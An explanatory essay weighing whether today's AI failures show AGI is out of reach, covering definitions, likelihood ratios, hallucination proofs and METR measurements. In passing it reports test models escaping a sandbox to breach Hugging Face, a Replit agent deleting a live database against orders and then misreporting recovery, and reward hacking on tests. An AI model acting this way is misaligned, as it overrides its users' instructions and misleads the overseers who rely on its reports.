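# Do the failures of today's AI systems show that artificial general intelligence is out of reach?

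## What AGI means, what counts as a failure, and three ways AGI could be unachievable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers disagree about whether they can, how soon, and what would count as success. People in this debate constantly cite the errors of existing AI products. Some conclude from these errors that nobody can build AGI, or at least that current methods won't come close. Others expect the same errors to delay AGI by some years. Others accept that AGI is possible but doubt that anyone could afford to run it, or that governments would allow it.

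In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that models being tested had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On September 3 it released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Whether the breach counts against Brockman's claim depends on what AGI means and what sort of failure the breach was.

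### Four definitions of AGI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, cites a definition from 1997, written in the context of international security, under which AGI would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Usage has changed since then, and people now tend to conflate a system's generality with its intelligence, which Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

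OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition says "most", a system could fail at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. The charter also sets no limit on price and does not require that anyone be able to buy the system. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, none of which has much to do with intelligence.

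The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters, uses a much more exact definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would disqualify a system that excels at all the others, so uneven performance matters far more than it does under the charter. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree a system meeting this definition exists before 2100.

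The most demanding version comes from an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges had in mind AI that could do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took this to mean systems already working on a large scale, including capable robots for physical jobs, at under $25 an hour. By that standard, even an "expensive superhuman AGI" would fall short. They put the chance of meeting the bar by 2043 at 0.4%, but they agree that AGI is possible, and indeed likely.

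During 2026, some people used looser senses of AGI to say that it had already arrived. Brockman was one of them. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brockman leaving readers to judge for themselves before adding "I think we're there." At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether he was making a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has declared AGI's arrival twice, in March because of the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and in September because of Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*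 points out that Huang has a commercial interest in the claim.

A more careful argument for the same conclusion, and one not tied to a product, comes from four scholars at the University of California San Diego, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen. They argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing language models are AGI by any standard we would apply to a person. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they look for breadth across domains and depth within them, and they sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert work, such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems; and revolutionary discovery. They hold that models have cleared the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. They reply to the complaint that models make things up by arguing that people have false memories and biases too, and nobody concludes from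 this that people lack general intelligence.

Many researchers are unpersuaded. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first promoted the idea of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first, Musser reports. Walsh and Chen may not disagree much about what Astra can do. Walsh wants AGI to match all human cognitive abilities, while Chen's group asks for roughly the generality of one person, so an odd childish blunder counts against Astra by Walsh's standard but hardly at all by Chen's. Hanna and Bender (2025) go further in *The Myth of AGI*, arguing that the term has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their own economic arrangements. A good example they give is a definition Microsoft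 and OpenAI once agreed on, under which, The Decoder reports, AGI also had to be capable of returning about $100 billion to early investors. A system that could do all human work but earned thin margins in a price war would have failed that test.

The choice of definition can settle the argument before anyone looks at the failures. Suppose a company builds a system, including robots, that does every job better than nearly any professional but costs twenty times the professional's wage. It would count as AGI under the wording of OpenAI's charter, but the expert panel and the contest judges would reject it. Now suppose the price falls to a tenth of the wage, but every government bans the system's sale and use. It would still count under the charter, and the panel and judges would still reject it, this time because nobody could buy or deploy it. Someone who says "AGI is not coming" may therefore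 be predicting a technical barrier, a high price or a ban.

### Built, paid for, allowed

Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build a system with AGI's abilities, regardless of price or law. Commercial viability is whether someone can build and run it at a cost that buyers and investors will bear. Regulatory permission is whether governments, courts or binding agreements let people build and use it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders separately estimate the chances of inventing the algorithms, lowering the running cost and avoiding derailment by regulation. Their estimate for lowering the running cost is by far the lowest.

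Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a small example of how AI can be capable of a task without being affordable. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, treats AGI as the capacity to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best run scored 99.9%, and that in another run it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800. Human testers received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 135 games in the whole series. Even if the run had covered all of them, Astra would have cost about $139 a game, nearly eight times the most a tester could earn for one.

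That is over the expert panel's limit of five times human cost. A test fee is a poor stand-in for a wage and AI prices tend to fall, so the figure is not a reliable forecast. It does show that a machine can be capable of a task but too expensive for anyone to use. ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways that the world is not.

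Permission is harder to illustrate, because the law played little part in Astra's case. OpenAI itself chose to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, so the abilities exist but most customers cannot use them. The American review before release is voluntary, as Constantin explains, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

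### Four kinds of failure

"Failure" is at least as broad a term as "AGI". The simplest kind of failure is an error from lack of ability, where the system tries to do what the user wanted but cannot. For example, it invents a source, miscounts, or loses track of a long task. Walsh's eight-year-old would expose errors of this kind.

Harmful acts by capable systems pursuing a task are a different kind of failure. The models that got into Hugging Face had to find a way out of one computing environment and into another, which most people could not do, so they were not incompetent at computing. One can argue that they were incompetent in another way, because they failed to grasp what the people who set the task would have wanted. That argument has some force if AGI is supposed to include good judgement, but less if the definition mentions only the quality of the work.

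Misuse occurs when a system does what its operator wants and the operator wants to cause harm. OpenAI classed Astra as "critical" under its safety framework, meaning that the model might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A criminal who used it that way would be relying on its competence.

Poor deployment or supervision covers failures that belong to the surrounding set-up: a firm gives a model a job without the tools, checks or limits that the job needs. These are easy to mistake for lack of ability. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra at its lowest reasoning setting above "none" scored 17.5% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 98.0% when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The model was the same in both runs. An observer who saw only the 17.5% would have drawn a false conclusion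 about what the model could do. (There is a case on the other side, since ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage under the sparser conditions too.)

Real incidents often mix the kinds. The Hugging Face breach involved capable models and also a sandbox that did not hold.

Of the four, only errors from lack of ability bear directly on technical feasibility, and they count as evidence against it only if three conditions hold. The missing ability must be one that AGI requires, the error must persist in a fair test, and the error must be one we would not expect if AGI were possible. People who argue from failures often skip the last condition.

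### How much a failure should change anyone's mind

Probability theory has a standard measure for this, the likelihood ratio. For the question of technical feasibility it is:

P(failure | AGI unattainable) / P(failure | AGI attainable)

The numerator is the chance of seeing the failure if nobody can ever build AGI, and the denominator is the chance of seeing it if somebody eventually can. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying a person's earlier odds that AGI is unattainable by this ratio gives their odds after seeing the failure. If the ratio is 1, even an embarrassing failure should leave those odds unchanged.

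An example with purely illustrative numbers is a chatbot that invents a court case. Someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is unattainable, which is odds of 0.25. If AGI is unattainable, errors like this are almost certain in 2026, say with a probability of 0.99. If AGI is attainable, they are still very likely, say 0.95, because a future system could be AGI even if current products are unreliable. Multiplying the odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, raises them from 0.25 to 0.26, and the probability rises from 20% to 20.7%.

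An error on a skill that AGI plainly needs might instead persist for ten years, through large increases in computing power and several new designs. Again for illustration, the chance of such an error might be 0.8 if AGI is unattainable and 0.2 if it is attainable. The ratio is then 4, so the same person's odds that AGI is unattainable should rise from 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. People who argue seriously that AI has hit a limit look for errors this persistent.

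The small updates from thousands of failures like the invented court case would add up if the failures were independent. A hundred independent failures, each with a ratio of 1.04, would multiply the odds by about 50. But invented citations from similar models share a cause. Once we know that such models invent citations, another example is nearly certain on either hypothesis, so its ratio is close to 1. A short list of unrelated, persistent failures may therefore be stronger evidence than a long list of similar ones.

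The same rule has to apply to successes. When ARC Prize published its human results on ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and cited the data as evidence. Its researchers had also guessed that efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs to work out a new game, would continue to separate people from machines. Astra passed the human baseline in September. Anyone who had treated the April gap as evidence of a permanent limit should have become less confident in that limit by a comparable amount when the gap closed.

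For harmful acts by capable systems, the ratio may even fall below 1. A break-in that takes real skill is somewhat more likely if AI is heading towards general competence than if it is stuck well short of it, so the Hugging Face breach is, if anything, slight evidence that AGI is feasible.

The result also depends on keeping the hypothesis fixed. An error might be strong evidence that scaling (improving models with more computing power, data and parameters, without a new design) will not produce AGI, but weak evidence that no design ever could. A ratio calculated for feasibility also does not apply to cost or law. A breach that barely changes the odds that AGI is feasible could still frighten customers or lead a legislature to act. It could also change what a developer is willing to release. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after finding that the model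 might be good enough at hacking to cross the company's critical threshold.

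## The case that failures reveal a limit

Sceptics who think today's failures point to a limit usually argue that certain mistakes keep coming back because of how language models work, and that larger models of the same kind will go on making them. If they are right, these are the errors that ought to change people's minds.

### Invented cases and a deleted database

When a language model confidently produces something false, people call it a hallucination. Some of the best-documented examples come from the courts. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. ChatGPT had made up the decisions and the quotations from them. When the judge and the other side asked about the decisions, the lawyers handed in what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and these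 cited more cases that did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, lists this case and others like it in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out fakes that nobody noticed.

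The total keeps rising, but new cases are becoming rarer. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter with more than five weeks to go, though some cases may not have reached the database yet. He thinks the decline is largely due to better models and tools, and he told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. If lawyers used AI more during the year, as seems likely, the rate per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the number of cases. Lawyers may also have become more careful, and a *Texas Lawyer* headline in November suggested that subtler errors may be replacing the fake citations.

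The other incident that sceptics often cite happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

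Neither incident proves much on its own. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, and a sensible set-up would have kept an experimental agent away from live data. Sceptics are more interested in the type of mistake. A clerk who had invented six cases would know it, and would not respond to a request for copies by making up the judgments too. To sceptics, such errors suggest that the system has learned what legal citations look like without learning what they are for.

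### Marcus on unusual cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has been making a version of this argument since the 1990s. In work published in 1998, he trained simple neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who saw 1010 copied as 1010, and 0110 as 0110, would guess that 1111 should be copied as 1111. The networks could copy new even numbers but failed on odd ones, typically turning the final 1 into a 0. They had learned how each digit behaved in the examples, but not the rule "repeat the input".

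Marcus thinks that modern systems have the same weakness on a much larger scale. He argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data, but no data set can cover the endless variety of unusual cases, which are rare individually but common together. He concludes that a system without explicit rules or a model of how the world works will keep failing in ways that are hard to predict. Such failures may not matter when a system suggests a film, but they matter a great deal when it drives a car. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus describes a Tesla that met a person carrying a stop sign in the road. The car recognised neither the person, whom the sign partly hid, nor the sign, which was not in its usual place, and the driver had to take over.

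Even if all of this is right, machines could still be intelligent. Marcus disputes that scaling alone will produce AGI, and most respondents to a 2025 survey of AI researchers also doubted it. He wants designs that combine neural networks with symbols and rules.

The argument's main weakness is that it doesn't specify in advance which cases are unusual enough to cause a failure. Any result can be explained afterward by whether the training data included something similar, so the argument is hard to refute and hard to use for forecasting. Current systems have also changed somewhat in the direction Marcus recommended. Many write and run computer programs while working on a problem, which gives them the kind of explicit rule that the 1998 networks lacked. Marcus says such systems support his view. He may be right, but then the limit applies to neural networks working alone, and developers are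 already working around it.

### Chollet on new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles and co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any person but can do nothing else.

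Chollet explains why models fail more mechanically than Marcus does. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that a language model collects millions of small functions while it learns to predict text. Given a prompt, the model retrieves some of these functions and applies them to the task. Chollet thinks this is mostly retrieval, even when it looks like learning a new skill from a few examples. If the task needs a function that the model never stored, the model fails. He compares this to an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training data contained no such sofas.

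This gives a clearer prediction than Marcus's argument: a bigger store of functions should help very little on tasks designed to be new. The prediction held for several years. On Chollet's first set of puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored about 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which spent much longer reasoning about each puzzle before answering, scored 76%. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance in adapting to new tasks. Harder versions of the puzzles followed, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the third.

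Chollet was right that more training on text would not be enough, and that models would have to do something extra during the test. But the low scores did not show a limit on language models in general, because o3 was still a language model, with additional training and more computation when answering. His point about efficiency still holds despite high scores on closed puzzle games, since a child needs far less experience than a language model to become competent at most things.

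### Small error rates over long tasks

Another argument needs no theory of why models fail. Suppose a task has *n* steps, that each step goes right with probability *p* if the earlier ones did, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing successfully is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this comes to about 37%. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, has used the same formula in talks to argue that systems that produce text one piece at a time will drift away from correct answers as the text gets longer. The argument appeals to sceptics because a 99% success rate per step sounds close to perfect but is almost certain to end in failure over 1,000 steps.

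The formula assumes that nobody corrects anything. Suppose instead that a checker looks at each step, catches a fraction *c* of the mistakes, and never rejects correct work. If it catches a mistake, the system tries that step once more, with the same chance of success as before. The step can now succeed in two ways. It can go right the first time, with probability *p*, or it can go wrong, get caught and go right on the second attempt, with probability (1 − p) × c × p. So:

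p′ = p + (1 − p)cp

For *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, *p′* is 0.99891.

| Chance of success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, no checking | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99%, with a 90% effective check and one retry | 99% | 90% | 34% |
| 99.9%, no checking | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A check that catches nine in ten mistakes has roughly the same effect as cutting the error rate tenfold, so the system can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If the system makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the check catches only half of those mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 60%.

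A serious objection from sceptics is that the checker is often the same model, or a similar one, and has the same blind spots. A model that misread a diagram may misread it again, in which case the retry adds almost nothing. Checking also can't undo some mistakes. If an agent deletes a live database, it can't recover the data unless somebody kept a backup. Checking is therefore most valuable where tests are easy to run and mistakes are reversible, as in much of programming, and less valuable in work such as negotiating a contract.

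The formula can also be too pessimistic when there is no checking, because it treats mistakes as independent. Suppose a model gets every step right on 99 tasks out of 100, but misunderstands the last task and gets every step wrong. Its accuracy per step is 99%, and it completes 99% of tasks rather than the 37% the formula predicts. Real systems are presumably somewhere between these extremes. Success rates on short tasks therefore can't show whether errors compound, so success on long tasks has to be measured directly.

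### Easy questions, asked more than once

AI has helped produce a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow, yet models of the same generation can miscount the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Both examples come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers built to measure how often good models get easy things wrong. The arithmetic above helps explain the contrast, because a program can check every line of a formal proof and reject the bad ones, but nothing checks the model's count of the mugs.

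The exam has 544 questions in 20 categories, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that are easy to explain, need no expertise, and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on single attempts. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

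This is probably the best current evidence for the sceptics' claim about reliability, but it is easy to read too much into it. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Each family of questions also grew from one that at least one of five models, including a small and cheap one, had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore consists of easy questions that are known to cause trouble, and the error rate on ordinary easy questions should be lower.

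The five best models each succeeded at least once in four attempts on every family. They evidently had the ability to answer these questions but did not do so every time. That inconsistency is a problem for a company that wants to automate its invoices, but it is different from lacking the ability. Of the 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison, the weakest was consistent on only 18.6% of families and the strongest on 92.4%. So stronger models are much more consistent, which is not what one would expect if consistency had hit a fixed ceiling.

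Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a detail the model failed to detect. A sceptic could fairly say that perception is a basic part of human intelligence and that more reasoning does not fix failures of perception. But the weakness is concentrated in vision, and better image processing might remove most of it without any change in how models reason.

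### Do language models have to invent facts?

Several researchers have gone beyond listing hallucinations and tried to prove that they are inevitable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a formal world in which every question has a correct answer that a computer program could produce. They call any model answer that differs from the correct one a hallucination. They show that no language model can learn every such set of correct answers, so any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong.

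Proofs of this type rely on diagonalisation. All possible language models can be listed as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and all possible questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. The correct answer to q₁ is then defined as something other than what M₁ answers, the correct answer to q₂ as something other than what M₂ answers, and so on down the list. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. More training does not help, because the improved model was already on the list.

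This proof is valid, but it has little to do with ChatGPT's invented court cases. It chooses the correct answers so that every model gets some of them wrong, and there is no reason to think that the facts about American case law have this structure. The argument also applies to any computer program, and to people if computation can describe human thinking. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) points out in reply that a model can be wrong about infinitely many possible questions and still be wrong very rarely, if those questions hardly ever come up.

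*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives an explanation that is closer to what happens in practice. It shows that training a model to produce text that resembles its training data leads to errors even if the data contain none. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model that has seen a birthday only once, or never, has little basis for an answer and will produce a plausible date. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none got it right. The analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on any particular type of neural network, so a new architecture would not automatically solve the problem.

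The second part of their explanation concerns tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, which is better than the zero it gets for admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by their scores will therefore tend to select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's real chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is:

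q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so responding "I don't know" scores better.

On this account, hallucination is avoidable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" will never hallucinate. Such a system would be useless for most purposes, and the hard part is building one that abstains but is still useful. The disagreement with Xu and colleagues is partly about definitions, since they require an answer to every question and Kalai's group does not. Most of Kalai's group worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the problem being fixable. But the fall in court cases during 2026 fits the group's view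 better than the view that the technology fabricates at a fixed rate.

The definition of a fact also causes problems in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, where a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the collection of documents that the training data come from. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. Even a correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination. The framework's results concern novelty as much as error, so they do not prove that models must produce falsehoods.

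### This design, or any machine

Marcus and Chollet argue that a particular design will not lead to AGI, while some other sceptics argue that no computer could achieve it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts these arguments by the kind of obstacle they describe. The table gives one example from each of the paper's categories.

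| Obstacle | Claim | Example | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No ordinary computer program can do what human minds do | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems | Any ordinary computer |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but would take impossibly long to run | Jerry Fodor on working out which facts are relevant, which Guerzhoy reads as a "may be" claim | Any ordinary computer |
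| Unlearnable | A program could do it in reasonable time, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | LeCun's argument that models need an internal model of the world | Systems that learn in this way |
| Not representable | This type of network cannot express the required process | Marcus on symbolic reasoning, on one reading | This type of network |
| Category error | The thing in question isn't a matter of computation, or of text alone | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller on meaning | Text-only models, or all computers, depending on the version |

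Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments belong in the "unlearnable" row, even when their proponents seem to be claiming something stronger. Large neural networks can represent a very wide range of processes, so the claim that a language model has no model of the world leaves open whether it could learn one. That question is partly empirical, and failures are relevant to it.

Failures have not been a very reliable guide to the limits of AI so far. In 2020 Bender and Koller noted that GPT-2, an early language model, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and predicted that no model trained purely on text could solve the problem. Later that year, GPT-3 could do simple sums. Guerzhoy suggests that either scaling had not yet reached its limit, or a model can learn something like a picture of the world from text alone. One wrong prediction doesn't refute the general argument, but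 it shows the risk of inferring from one model's failure that all models of its kind must fail.

If AI products became perfectly reliable tomorrow, Marcus and Chollet would lose most of their evidence, as they should, because both make claims about how systems behave. The formula for compounding errors would still be correct, but with *p* close to 1 it would no longer be a reason for pessimism. *Humanity's First Exam* would become a test that everyone passes. Penrose's argument and the diagonal proof about hallucination would be unaffected in principle, since neither relies on chatbots making mistakes.

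A more recent theorem also does not depend on observed failures. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), an AI system that is both accurate and trusted cannot be a human-level reasoner. Under the paper's strict definitions, an accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and a trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. A human-level reasoner can solve every problem for which a human can give a provably correct solution. The theorem covers tasks such as checking whether a program behaves as intended.

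The proof uses a program that refers to the system and does the opposite of whatever the system predicts. An accurate system has to decline to answer, because either answer would be false. A person who trusts the system can work out that it will decline, and from that what the program does, so the person solves a problem that the system can't. But a system can be an AGI without solving every problem built specifically to defeat it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that is occasionally wrong, as all people are.

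### A proof that learning human-like AI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument of this kind. It accepts that the human mind may be a kind of computation, and so that AGI is possible in principle, but denies that anyone could build it in practice by training a system on data about people. It argues that the training problem is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations involved that no realistic amount would be enough.

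They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The only limit on the program is a maximum size, *K*.

Her goal is also very modest. For a situation *s*, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of behaviours that would be human-like. Her program *A* has to satisfy:

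Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, it is 1%. The term ε(n) is a small margin, where *n* is the amount of information needed to describe a situation. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that the problem is intractable.

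The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, you receive examples, each a string of zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either some small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to decide which is true.

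If Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, you could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. You would run the method several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, no good program exists. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

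Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" for a human mind. They also think that their theorem predicts the errors we see in AI systems, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. The theorem does not depend on those errors, and they do little to confirm it, since today's systems would be about as likely to make them if AGI were attainable. If one treats every success as a sign of weak testing, successes can't count against the theorem either.

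Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is flawed because it uses *D* for two different things. *D* stands for human behaviour in different situations when they introduce the problem, but for any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly when they use Ingenia's method on Perfect-vs-Chance. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people who play chess mostly follow the rules, and people who write sentences mostly follow a grammar. An arbitrary distribution, however, could have labels that come from a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail completely on data like this, in which case there is no contradiction.

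To show that the argument goes wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. On his reading, van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

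This seems to be a decisive objection to the proof as it stands. It also undermines the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her clean data and a low target, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution.

Someone might still repair the proof. Guerzhoy thinks they would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to reason about it mathematically, and then account for learning methods' built-in tendencies, which suit some kinds of data. For example, networks designed for images learn images more easily than a blind search would, and a design that suits human behaviour equally well may or may not exist. One possible repair uses the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including some whose outputs are very hard to learn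 from examples. But people have small working memories and usually need pen and paper for this, and the learning problem may become much easier if the data include what they write down.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. They are right on that narrower point, and the claim that AGI is inevitable was one of their main targets.

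In his later paper, Guerzhoy raises a more general problem with the view that human-level language is intractable for physical processes. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use it. If the task were intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened, or computer scientists are wrong in their standard assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem does not apply to evolution, because evolution did not work by learning from samples of human behaviour. But that answer leaves open the possibility of building AGI by a method other than learning from such samples.

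## The case that failures only delay AGI

People who think today's failures will only delay AGI can accept that the failures are real, because they think each one has a cause that engineers can find and reduce. If an agent deletes a live database because it had access to one, the company can take away the access. If a model guesses at birthdays because its developers rewarded guessing, they can change the scoring. On this view, a long list of failures means engineers have a lot of work to do, but they can finish it.

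The argument needs evidence that errors shrink from one model to the next. An engineer's confidence that a bug can be fixed is weak evidence if the bug remains after five redesigns. Supporters therefore rely on measurements of successive models on the same tests, the best known of which come from METR.

### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on AI tests were rising quickly but it was unclear what they meant for real work.

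METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. It runs each model six times on each task, and reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model scores well by a route the task's designers did not intend.

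Models tend to do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵇ must equal 1/4. If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. If *b* is 2/3, so that success falls more gradually, the 80% horizon is only one hour.

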